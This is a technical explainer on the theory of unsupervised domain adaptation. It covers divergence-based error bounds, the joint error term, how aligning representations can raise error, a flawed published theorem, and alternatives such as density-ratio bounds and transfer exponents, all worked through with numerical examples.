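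Estimating W₁ is difficult when inputs have many dimensions. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) uses a result in which the chance that a sample of size n lies further than r from the distribution it was drawn from falls as exp(−C·n·r^D), where D is the number of dimensions and C is a constant. Halving r at the same confidence takes 2^D times as much data, which is about a million times as much for 20 dimensions. The paper's bound for domain adaptation has no joint-error term, so its assumptions must rule out cases like the user who regards newsletters as spam.

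We can drop λ without that assumption by measuring the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves that the gap between source and target error is at most β times the Wasserstein distance between these joint distributions, where β is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A change in labelling increases this distance, but measuring it requires target labels.

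*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) also uses joint distributions, because a classifier can fail on the target even when the HΔH-divergence between inputs is low. It defines a divergence over an additional class of functions and limits it with the label shift assumption from the pneumonia example.

*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (Wan, Mu and Kaski, 2026) adapts the Wasserstein bound to networks that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. The paper assumes that each class of graph comes from a random process that gives every node a hidden position and connects nodes according to their positions. The bound's term for the shift is the product of the distance between the hidden distributions, a factor for the complexity of the model class, and a factor for the size of the graphs and the stability of the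 network. Since these factors multiply, a shift adds less to the bound when the model is simple or the graphs are large. The paper presents the bound as a source of qualitative predictions and says it is not a tight numerical estimate of error without further conditions.

### f-divergences: how much the frequencies have changed

An f-divergence depends only on the density ratio, written here as r(x). One chooses a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averages it over the source:

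D_φ(T‖S) = E_S[φ(r(x))]

Choosing φ(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, and ½|r − 1| gives total variation. These divergences don't depend on the distances between inputs or on the model class. The measures can therefore rank the same shifts very differently, as three of the examples show. The source is uniform on [0, 1] in the first two of these examples.

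| Measure | Target uniform on [0.5, 1.5] | Target uniform on [0.25, 0.75] | Even against odd third decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the H-divergence (thresholds) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence (thresholds) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance W₁ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence of target from source | infinite | 0.69 | infinite |

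The KL divergence is infinite when some set of inputs has positive probability under the target but zero probability under the source, even if all models in H make the same predictions on those inputs.

Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, brought the model class back in. They wanted a theory for domain-adversarial training, a method that trains a network to classify source data while making its representations of the two domains hard to tell apart. The method takes its inspiration from the HΔH-divergence, but what it actually reduces is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another f-divergence. Their bound adds the following quantity to the source error and λ:

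max |E_S[ℓ(h, h′)] − E_T[φ*(ℓ(h, h′))]| over all h′ in H

Here ℓ is the loss between two models' answers, and φ*(t) is the largest value of xt − φ(x) over all x ≥ 0. If φ*(t) = t and ℓ counts disagreements, this is the difference in disagreement that the HΔH-divergence maximises.

Acuna and colleagues also stated that their quantity never exceeds the f-divergence itself. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, point out that this is false because of the absolute value. For example, the Pearson divergence has φ*(t) = t + t²/4. Suppose the source and target are identical, and H contains h and its opposite. The two models disagree everywhere, so the quantity is at least |1 − 1.25| = 0.25, although the Pearson divergence between identical domains is 0. The bound still holds, but it adds at least 25 percentage points even though there is no shift. In Wang and Mao's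 experiments, the version with the absolute value grew explosively during training. Acuna and colleagues' own algorithm omits the absolute value.

Wang and Mao remove the absolute value and add a scaling factor t. For the KL divergence their measure is

D(h) = max { t · E_T[ℓ(h, h′)] − log E_S[exp(t · ℓ(h, h′))] } over all h′ in H and all t

and the bound becomes

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D(h)) + λ

This measure never exceeds the ordinary KL divergence, so the result improves on earlier bounds that used the KL divergence. But it limits the error rate less tightly than a bound that uses a plain difference in disagreement. When ℓ counts disagreements, the expression in braces reaches the KL divergence between two disagreement rates, and by a standard inequality the square root is at least twice their difference. For the trained threshold at 0.65 in the earlier worked example, D(h) is about 0.53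 and the square root is 1.03, whereas the HΔH-divergence added 0.5.

The measure has been more useful as a training objective. On Office-Home, a set of 15,500 images in four styles such as clip art and photographs, networks trained to reduce a symmetric version of the measure classified an average of 70.2% of target images correctly. Acuna and colleagues' method averaged 68.5%, and a network without adaptation averaged 46.1%. These results do not test whether the bound's numerical value is close to the error.

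Wang and Mao also tighten the bound by restricting H to models with a source error of at most r. This excludes comparisons such as the one between the thresholds at 0 and 0.5, which produced the whole excess in the worked example. With r = 0.1, only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 remain, where source and target inputs are equally common. The restricted divergence is therefore 0, and the bound falls from 0.55 to 0.05, the true target error.

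If r is too small, it can exclude the best joint model, and the lowest joint error among the remaining models may then be larger than λ. In the worked example, the threshold at 0.6 has no source error, so it is kept for any choice of r. With real data, unlabelled target inputs are not enough to tell whether any remaining model also does well on the target.

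## The joint error term: why a small divergence does not ensure success

Unlabelled data can show that the models in a class H disagree with each other about equally often in both domains, but not that any of them is right in both. The joint error λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any single model in H can achieve, so it is low only if one model can do well in both domains. When λ is high, a model can get every source input right and every target input wrong, even if the divergence between the domains is tiny.

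### What makes the joint error large

One cause is conflicting labels. If an input occurs in both domains but has a different correct label in each, every model gets it wrong in one of them. The best that a model can do is to be wrong in the domain where the input is rarer. If each input has a single correct label within a domain, this gives a minimum for every class of models:

λ ≥ Σ min{p_S(x), p_T(x)}, summed over the inputs x whose labels differ

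In the invented mailbox, newsletters make up 20% of source mail and 30% of target mail. If the new user regards them as spam, λ is at least 0.2 however large the class of filters is. With only filters h and h′ in the class, λ was 0.3.

λ can also be high when no label changes, because the models in H may be too simple to express the rule that both domains share. Noise in the labels raises it too, since even the best model then makes errors in each domain. A larger class of models can help only when the models are too simple.

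Measuring λ requires labelled data from both domains. One can train a model on the two sets together and add up its error rates on fresh data from each. No model's sum is below λ, so this sum is an upper estimate of λ, apart from sampling error. But with 400 labelled target inputs, one can also measure the trained model's target error directly, to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which makes a bound unnecessary.

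Researchers without target labels usually assume that λ is small. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that this term is "often considered to be minute", *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) describes the same assumption, and both papers argue that λ needs attention. The assumption is reasonable for product reviews, because people judge reviews of any product in much the same way. However, λ is small only if H contains a model that comes close to their judgement, and people's consistency doesn't show that it does.

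### Source points between target points

Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which source and target share a labelling rule, the divergence is small and λ is close to 1. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S |
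| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each domain is uniform over its six points. H contains thresholds, which in this example output 1 below the cut-off and 0 at or above it.

Two thresholds disagree on the points between their cut-offs. Because source and target points alternate, the numbers of each in any such stretch differ by at most one. The rate at which two thresholds disagree therefore differs by at most 1/6 between the domains, so half the divergence is 1/6. A threshold used as a domain classifier would reach a balanced accuracy of only 58%.

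λ is 5/6, the lowest sum of source and target error that any threshold achieves. A threshold between positions 1 and 2 labels all source points correctly and five of the six target points wrongly, so its errors add up to 5/6. Moving it to the right past one source point and one target point raises the source error by 1/6 and lowers the target error by 1/6, so the sum stays the same.

Now suppose that training on source data produces the threshold with its cut-off at position 1, which labels everything 0.

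| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Source error | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1/6 |
| Joint error λ | 5/6 |
| Bound on target error | 1 |
| True target error | 1 |

The bound holds with equality. Without λ, it would limit the target error to at most 17% for a model that is wrong on every target point. With 1,000 points in each domain, half the divergence falls to 0.001 and λ rises to 0.999, but the model that labels everything 0 still has a target error of 1.

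Ben David and colleagues state the constants loosely. They give the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the distance between neighbouring points. They draw the twelve-point case with ξ = 2/23, which would make the divergence about 0.09 and λ about 0.91. The correct values are 1/3 for the divergence, counting its factor of 2, and 5/6 for λ. Their conclusion still holds, because the divergence goes to 0 and λ to 1 as the points get closer together.

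The example satisfies covariate shift because no point occurs in both domains, so a single labelling function covers all twelve points. Ben-David and colleagues argue that the trouble does not come from the lack of overlap, because giving every missing point a very small probability would make the supports coincide and hardly change the other quantities. A learner would then need enough source data to encounter those rare points.

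### Why no learner can manage without a small λ

The model in the example was chosen using source data alone. Ben David and colleagues prove that also using unlabelled target data to choose the model cannot help in general. Take any class H with finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs, and any ε > 0. There exist a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution, at most ε apart in HΔH-divergence, with the following property. For every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling function that satisfies covariate shift gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

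The proof uses two cases that both keep the interleaved points, with every source point labelled 0. Every target point is labelled 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the cases apart because it receives only labelled source points and unlabelled target points, and their distribution is the same in both.

Whatever model the learner returns, it gets each target point wrong either when the target labels are all 1 or when they are all 0, but not both. Its target errors under the two labelings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Since this holds for every sample, at least one of the labelings must give an error of 1/2 or more for at least half of all samples, weighted by probability.

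The argument extends from thresholds to any class with a finite VC dimension. Two large random samples from one continuous distribution share no points, but such a class can barely distinguish them, so the samples can replace the alternating points.

When all target labels are 0, the threshold that labels everything 0 is always right, so λ is 0. When they are all 1, λ is 5/6. A learner that knew λ to be small could therefore rule out the all-1 labelling and return the right model. The proof also shows that no method can estimate λ from source labels and unlabelled inputs, because the same data are compatible with both values.

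These are worst cases. Labels rarely alternate from one point to the next, and assuming that nearby inputs mostly share a label would rule such cases out. But unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this assumption about target labels. Ben David and colleagues also prove that a small λ does not guarantee success without a small divergence. When both are small, the covariate shift assumption is unnecessary.

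### How aligning the domains can raise λ

Many adaptation methods, including domain-adversarial training, are designed to reduce the first two terms of the bound by changing the representation, the features a network computes from its inputs. But H then consists of classifiers that use the new representation, so λ depends on what information the representation keeps. *Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) observes that most such methods align the overall distributions in the hope that this will also align the classes.

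Zhao and colleagues built an example in which a representation aligns the domains perfectly but reverses the classes. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The correct label is 1 for source inputs above −0.5 and for target inputs below 1.5. A model that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain. The representation then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. H contains the models that output 1 on a single interval.

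| | Original inputs | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs labelled 1 | above −0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Target inputs labelled 1 | below 1.5 | below 0.5 |
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound for a model with no source error | 1 | 1 |
| True target error of such a model | at most 0.5 | 1 |

After alignment, both domains are uniform on [0, 1], and every value has opposite labels in the two domains. Any model must be wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its source error and target error add up to 1. Reducing the source error therefore raises the target error by the same amount.

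The bound is 1 both before and after alignment, because the fall in the divergence and the rise in λ cancel out. But the actual target error rises, since an interval model with no source error gets at most half of the target inputs wrong before alignment and all of them wrong afterward.

If the representation instead maps each target input x to 2 − x, the target is again uniform on [0, 1], but the label is now 1 above 0.5 in both domains and λ stays at 0. Unlabelled target data give no reason to prefer this map to the harmful one.

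Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reach the same result with a simpler representation, which keeps one of two features. The features, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, and the correct label is 1 whenever b is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each feature is uniform in both domains, so keeping either one gives perfect alignment. The rules "1 if b is positive" and "1 if a is negative" both have zero error on the source, but on the target the rule for a is always wrong, while the rule for b is still always right.

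The labelling rule for the original inputs is the same in both domains, but once the representation drops b, a positive value of a means label 0 in the source and label 1 in the target. Alignment can therefore violate the covariate shift assumption even when the original inputs satisfy it. Johansson and colleagues also prove that fixing a representation can never lower λ, because the models that use it are a subset of the models the network could express.

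*Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on a task where a classifier learns from synthetic images and must then recognise real ones. The paper took fixed representations from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and from networks trained with two adversarial alignment methods. For each representation, it trained a new classifier on labelled data from both domains and added the classifier's errors on the two domains. The sum was substantially higher for both aligned representations than for ResNet-50. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also found that adversarial training made the classes harder to separate.

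Alignment can still do more good than harm when it raises λ, because a fall in the divergence can make up for some increase in λ. On Office-31, a set of photographs of everyday objects from three sources, Liu and colleagues list an average target accuracy of 76.1% for ResNet-50 without adaptation and 82.7% for DANN, the original form of domain-adversarial training. They measured λ on a different dataset, where DANN was one of the two methods that raised it. Their own method leaves the representation fixed and retrains only the classifier, on examples altered to fill the gap between the domains. This keeps λ from rising, but its value is still unknown. The experiments in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) suggest that λ matters most when the shift is large.

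### A minimum error when label proportions differ

Perfect alignment also causes errors when one label is more common in the target than in the source. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any representation and any classifier that uses it,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

This holds when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, as measured by d_JS. The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, d_JS lies between 0 and 1.

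Suppose the two labels are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target. The squared Jensen-Shannon distance between these proportions is about 0.147. If the representation aligns the domains perfectly, the distance between the feature distributions is 0, so the source and target errors must add up to at least half of 0.147, or about 7%.

The true minimum in this case is much higher. When the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them outputs 1 equally often in both. If it outputs 1 for half the inputs, it must misclassify at least 40% of target inputs, because 90% of them have the label 1. If it outputs 1 for 90% of inputs, it must misclassify at least 40% of source inputs. For any share in between, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues use the inequality behind this argument in their proof, but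 it loses most of its strength when they convert it to Jensen-Shannon distances.

The direct argument also covers partial alignment. The source and target errors add up to at least the difference in label proportions minus the total variation distance between the feature distributions. In this example, both errors can be 0 only if that distance is at least 0.4. Some methods use separate maps for source and target, but this does not avoid either limit, because both depend only on the distributions of the resulting features.

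*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* gives a medical example. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) is more common at another, alignment may match the pneumonia cases at the first hospital with the cardiomegaly cases at the second.

Alignment can fail even when both domains have the same label proportions. In Zhao and colleagues' example with the shifted intervals, half of the inputs in each domain have the label 1, so the lower bound is 0, but the two errors add up to 1.

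To look for the effect in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to recognise digits in three datasets: MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. The mix of digits differs between the datasets. In the four source and target pairs that they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, peaked, and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

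They then made the proportions more unequal. In one experiment they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. If all the digits had been equally common at first, the reduced group would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target in both experiments. With perfect alignment, the two errors would then add up to at least 27%. Averaged over five runs, target accuracy declined more than with the original datasets, as the theory predicts.

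The experiments do not isolate the cause of the decline. Zhao and colleagues plot the accuracy without adaptation as a single level, so readers cannot tell whether a network trained on source data alone would also have peaked and declined. They also did not track λ during training. The larger decline with less balanced data supports their explanation, but the lower bound only sets a minimum for the error and does not imply that the error will rise during training. Stopping at the peak requires target labels, which the method is meant to work without.

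### Replacing λ with the difference between labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues wanted a bound without λ, which they consider pessimistic and usually intractable. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

For models that answer only 0 or 1, the d(S, T) in Theorem 4.1 equals half the HΔH-divergence, which compares the domains only on sets of inputs where models in H can disagree. The theorem's last term comes from the simpler bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which compares the domains on all possible sets of inputs. Theorem 4.1 would therefore combine the smaller divergence with a last term that does not depend on H. Under covariate shift, that term is 0, so a small divergence and a low source error would guarantee a low target error.

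That contradicts the impossibility theorem, and the interleaved points are a counterexample. If both domains share one labelling function, which is 1 at the target points and 0 at the source points, the last term is 0. The model that labels everything 0 has a source error of 0, and half the divergence is 1/6. Theorem 4.1 therefore limits the model's target error to 1/6, but its actual target error is 1.

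The mistake is in the first step of the proof in the appendix:

ε_T(h, f_T) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + d(S, T)

This step relies on a lemma that limits how much the disagreement between two functions can change between domains. The lemma requires both functions to belong to H, but the proof applies it to h and the labelling function f_T, which need not be in H. With the interleaved points, the model that labels everything 0 disagrees with the labelling function on every target point but no source points, so the disagreement changes by 1, whereas the lemma would limit the change to 1/6. The same mistake occurs with f_S in the proof's alternative route. The proof also uses a triangle inequality that the paper states only for functions in H, which is harmless because the inequality holds for any functions.

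The conference version, *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, gives the theorem in the same form. *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* later presented the bound as a way to avoid λ.

Requiring H to contain the labelling functions repairs the proof, but the repaired theorem is no tighter than the ordinary three-term bound. If f_T belongs to H, it is a candidate for the best joint model. It has no target error and a source error of E_S|f_S − f_T|, so λ cannot exceed E_S|f_S − f_T|. Similarly, if f_S belongs to H, λ cannot exceed E_T|f_S − f_T|.

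In one example that Zhao and colleagues offer, their bound seems tighter, but its last term and λ are both 1/2. The example uses the original inputs from their shifted-interval problem and models that output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. They give λ as 1, but the model that outputs 0 only from −1 to −0.5 is right on all source inputs and half of the target inputs, which makes λ 1/2.

*Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that when the labelling functions are equal, one can validly remove λ by going back to the simpler bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The divergence must then cover all sets of inputs again. For the interleaved points, the total variation is 1, so the simpler bound gives the correct limit of 1.

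Zhao and colleagues' other two results do not depend on Theorem 4.1. The shifted-interval example needs only arithmetic, and the lower bound has a separate proof.

### Whether λ vanishes for large models

Another response is to keep the three-term bound but drop λ, in the expectation that stronger models will make it negligible. *Euclid's Gift* does this for models trained on geometry and tested on spatial reasoning.

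The joint error λ is plausibly small for some pairs of tasks. If no input occurs in both domains and each input has one correct answer, a hypothesis class H that contains every function has a λ of 0. But enlarging H to reduce λ can also raise the divergence.

With the interleaved points, for example, suppose we replace the thresholds with models that output 1 on at most k separate intervals. Each additional interval can pick out one more target point, which lowers λ by 1/6. Two such models can disagree on up to 2k intervals, so each additional interval also raises half the divergence by 1/3, up to its maximum of 1.

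| Class H | Half the divergence | λ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| At most 1 interval | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| At most 2 intervals | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| At most 3 intervals | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| At most 4 intervals | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| At most 5 intervals | 1 | 1/6 | 7/6 |
| At most 6 intervals | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The largest class reduces λ to 0, but the bound is still as uninformative as it was for thresholds. The sum of the divergence term and λ is at least 1 for all of these classes, because each contains the model that labels everything 0, which has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.

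A similar relation holds for any class in which λ is 0. Suppose h* is always right in both domains, and h is another model in H with no source error. The two models never disagree on the source, and on the target they disagree exactly where h is wrong. Half the divergence is therefore at least the target error of h. When λ is 0, a small divergence means that every model in H with low source error also has low target error.

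For *Euclid's Gift*, a class broad enough to contain a near-perfect model probably also contains one that solves the geometry problems but fails the spatial tasks. The disagreement between those two models would push half the divergence close to 1. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe this divergence directly, because no dataset covers the full range of spatial tasks. After geometry training, the models' average score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, rose from 36.6% to 41.8%. This is evidence that the training transfers to spatial tasks, but a small divergence is only one possible explanation, and the remaining error is substantial.

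More capacity cannot resolve conflicting labels either, unless the input shows which domain it comes from. Suppose the spam filter also sees the recipient's address. A large enough model could then treat newsletters as spam for the new user and ordinary mail for everyone else, which would reduce λ from 0.2 to 0. But the address also lets a domain classifier separate the two mailboxes perfectly. For the class of all filters, half the divergence would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the bound for a filter with no source error would rise from 70% to 100%.

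*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) describes the joint error as an irreducible term and argues that analysing the error of pre-trained models requires new theoretical tools.

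## Why a large divergence need not mean failure

Enlarging a class of models until it contains one that does well on both domains usually makes the divergence large, and the bound then allows any error rate on the target. Yet many large models do well on data that plainly differ from their training data, as Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri point out in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024). A large divergence can be harmless if it comes from a pair of models unrelated to the trained one, if the source contains plenty of the inputs that make up the target, if the trained model has the right form to extrapolate, or if that model ignores the features that changed.

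### The worst pair of models may be irrelevant

Ben David and colleagues constructed two problems that give a learner the same data but have opposite outcomes. When the construction's one free parameter is 0.05, source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are uniform on [0.95, 1]. H contains the thresholds that output 1 below a cut-off and 0 at or above it. The problems differ only in their target labels, which are all 1 in problem A and all 0 in problem B. The learner never sees these labels.

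With enough source data, training produces the cut-off at 0.85. Among source inputs, this cut-off mislabels only those above 0.95, and it labels every target input 0.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half the divergence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Joint error λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bound on target error | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| True target error | 1 | 0 |

Half the divergence is 0.95 because the thresholds at 0.95 and 1 disagree on 5% of source inputs and 100% of target inputs. The best joint model in problem A is the threshold at 1, which labels everything 1 and is wrong on 10% of source inputs. In problem B, it is the trained threshold.

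In the bound, the divergence stands in for the change, from source to target, in how often the trained model and the best joint model disagree. In problem B, the two are the same model, so the actual change is zero, and using it instead of the divergence would lower the bound from 1.05 to 0.10. In problem A, they disagree on 15% of source inputs and all target inputs, so the actual change is 0.85 and using it gives a bound of exactly 1. The divergence is therefore close to the actual change in problem A and irrelevant in problem B, but someone would need target labels to know which problem they have.

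Restricting H to models with low source error, as Wang and Mao propose, does not remove this difficulty. The thresholds with source error below 10% have cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.90. They agree on every target input and disagree on at most 10% of source inputs, so half the restricted divergence is 0.10. The bound falls to 0.20 in problem B. In problem A it rises to 1.20, because every remaining threshold gets all target inputs wrong and the lowest joint error among them is 1.05.

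Re-weighting the source data to resemble the target also has opposite effects in the two problems. Only source inputs above 0.95 keep any weight, and their labels are all 1, so the learner now picks the threshold at 1. Target error falls from 1 to 0 in problem A and rises from 0 to 1 in problem B. The weighted source has the same input distribution as the target, so the divergence is 0 in both problems, but λ becomes 0 in problem A and 1 in problem B. Like aligning representations, re-weighting can remove the divergence but leave λ as large as the divergence was.

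Covariate shift is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a source-trained model to do well on the target data. It holds in problem A, where the model fails completely, but not in problem B, where the model is always right.

### A broad source can cover a narrow target

When the two domains do share their labels, a bound on the density ratio can replace the divergence. Suppose no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source. The target error adds up the target probabilities of all the inputs that h gets wrong, and each of these is at most B times the source probability of the same input:

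ε_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) = Σ r(x) · p_S(x) ≤ B · ε_S(h), summed over the inputs x that h gets wrong

where r(x) is the density ratio. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this kind of guarantee folklore. It has no divergence term and no λ, and it multiplies the source error where the three-term bound adds to it. Only three entries in the table of bounds by Redko and colleagues multiply in this way.

Let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.9, 1]. The target density on [0.9, 1] is ten times the source density, so B is 10. For threshold classifiers, half the divergence is 0.9. In the table, λ is set to 0.

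| Source error | Density-ratio bound | Three-term bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 90.1% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 92% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The density-ratio bound can be exact. If the correct cut-off is 0.95 and the trained one is 0.955, the source error is 0.5% and the target error is 5%, which is exactly the bound. The density-ratio bound also goes to zero as the source error does, whereas the three-term bound never falls below 90%, however good the model is.

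In the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) points out that the multiplied bound may be meaningless when no model can reach zero source error. If 10% of labels are pure noise, every model has a source error of at least 10%, and a ratio of 10 makes the bound vacuous. One remedy is to count only the excess error, the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves for squared error that the target excess is at most the largest density ratio times the source excess. The comparison has to be with the best possible predictor, not just the best one in H. In problem A, where the density ratio is 20, the trained threshold is the best in H on the source, so its excess over the best model in H is 0, yet it gets every target input wrong.

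The largest ratio of target to source density is a worst case, because a small region can determine it. Suppose 99% of the target matches the source, and the other 1% falls in a region that contains 0.01% of source inputs. The density ratio there is about 101, so multiplying a source error of 1% by it gives a vacuous bound of over 100%. The total variation between the domains is only about 0.01, and adding that to the source error limits the target error to about 2%.

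A small density ratio is also of limited use when the learner knows a good class of models for the target but not for the source. In a theorem from Ben-David's slides, no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect model for the target. To reach 10% error with 90% confidence, any learner may still need about √(0.6N) examples from the two domains together, where N is the number of possible inputs. For images of 100 black or white pixels, that is about 870 trillion examples.

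### Why direction matters

If the two domains in the table above are swapped, half the divergence is still 0.9, but the guarantee no longer holds. A model trained on [0.9, 1] has no data from the other 90% of the interval, and could be wrong on all of it with no source error. The HΔH-divergence, total variation and the Wasserstein distance are all symmetric, so each has the same value whether the source is the broad domain or the narrow one.

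Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, introduced a measure that is not symmetric and takes the model class into account. Write e_S(h) and e_T(h) for the excess errors of h over the best model in H on each domain. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if some constant C satisfies

e_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · e_S(h) for every h in H

An exponent of 1 means the target excess is at most C times the source excess. With an exponent of 2 and a C of 1, a source excess of 1% allows a target excess of up to 10%. Reducing the source excess to 0.01% lowers that limit to 1%.

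In one example, the source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the correct threshold is 0.5. No threshold has a target error of more than twice its source error, so the transfer exponent is 1 and C is 2. Half the HΔH-divergence is still 0.5, because the thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on half the source and all of the target.

Another of their examples shows the asymmetry. In a simple version, inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the correct label changes at 0. Inputs are uniform in the first domain. In the second, their density at x is |x|, so they are rare near 0. A threshold at a small distance t from 0 misclassifies a fraction t/2 of inputs in the first domain and t²/2 in the second.

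| Source | Target | Half the divergence | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density \|x\| | Uniform | 0.25 | 2% | 10% |
| Uniform | Density \|x\| | 0.25 | 2% | 0.08% |

In the first row, the source has few examples near the boundary, where the learner needs them, and the exponent is 2. The density ratio is infinite at 0, so the density-ratio bound fails, but better training still brings the target error to zero. In the second row, the exponent is 1/2, and source data are more useful than the same amount of target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer.

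These exponents also change the estimate of how useful source data are. Under the additive bound, even unlimited DVD reviews stop helping once the learner has enough clothing reviews. With a finite transfer exponent ρ, there is no such limit. As *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) explains, n source examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. If ρ is 2, then 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples, and a billion are about as useful as 32,000.

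However, the exponent is finite only if the best source model in H is also the best target model. This condition fails in problem A, and unlabelled data cannot show whether it holds.

Similar measures exist for methods without a fixed class of models, such as nearest neighbours. They compare how often target and source inputs fall within a small distance of the same point, and track how the ratio grows as that distance shrinks. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that such measures do not require the density ratio to be well defined. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a method whose guaranteed error depends on the two input distributions only through a function of this kind. The method can be used without knowing that function.

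In a later paper, *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) define the weak modulus δ(e) as the largest target excess error of any model in H whose source excess error is at most e. For any e below 0.05, δ(e) is 1 in problem A and 0 in problem B. The divergence, the density ratio and the transfer exponent each give an upper limit on δ(e). When the divergence is large, the limit it gives is high, but δ(e) may still be small.

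### A model of the right form can extrapolate

In the examples so far, success depended on how the source inputs covered the target. A model can also succeed where there are no source inputs, if the source data determine its parameters and those parameters are correct everywhere.

Suppose y = wx plus noise with variance σ², and the learner fits a line through the origin to n source examples. Inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in both domains, but their mean is 0 in the source and 10 in the target. The domains barely overlap. A classifier that assigns inputs below 5 to the source and those above 5 to the target makes about three errors per ten million inputs, and the probability density at 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high in the target as in the source.

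The fitted slope differs from w by an amount whose square averages about σ²/n. At input x, the prediction is off by that amount times x, so the excess squared error is σ²/n times the average of x². This average is 1 on the source and 10² + 1 = 101 on the target:

target excess error ≈ 101 σ²/n

With 10,000 examples and σ² = 1, the excess error on the target distribution is about 0.01, compared with an unavoidable error of 1 from noise. The model's predictions are therefore almost as good as possible, even though the target inputs are unlike any it was trained on.

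*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) generalises this calculation. It assumes that the problem is well specified, meaning that the class of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels. It proves that ordinary maximum-likelihood training on n source examples then has an excess loss on the target of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. I_S measures how precisely source data determine each parameter, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter raises the loss on the target. For the line above, the trace is 101. The result requires no bound on the density ratio, and no other method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabelled target data.

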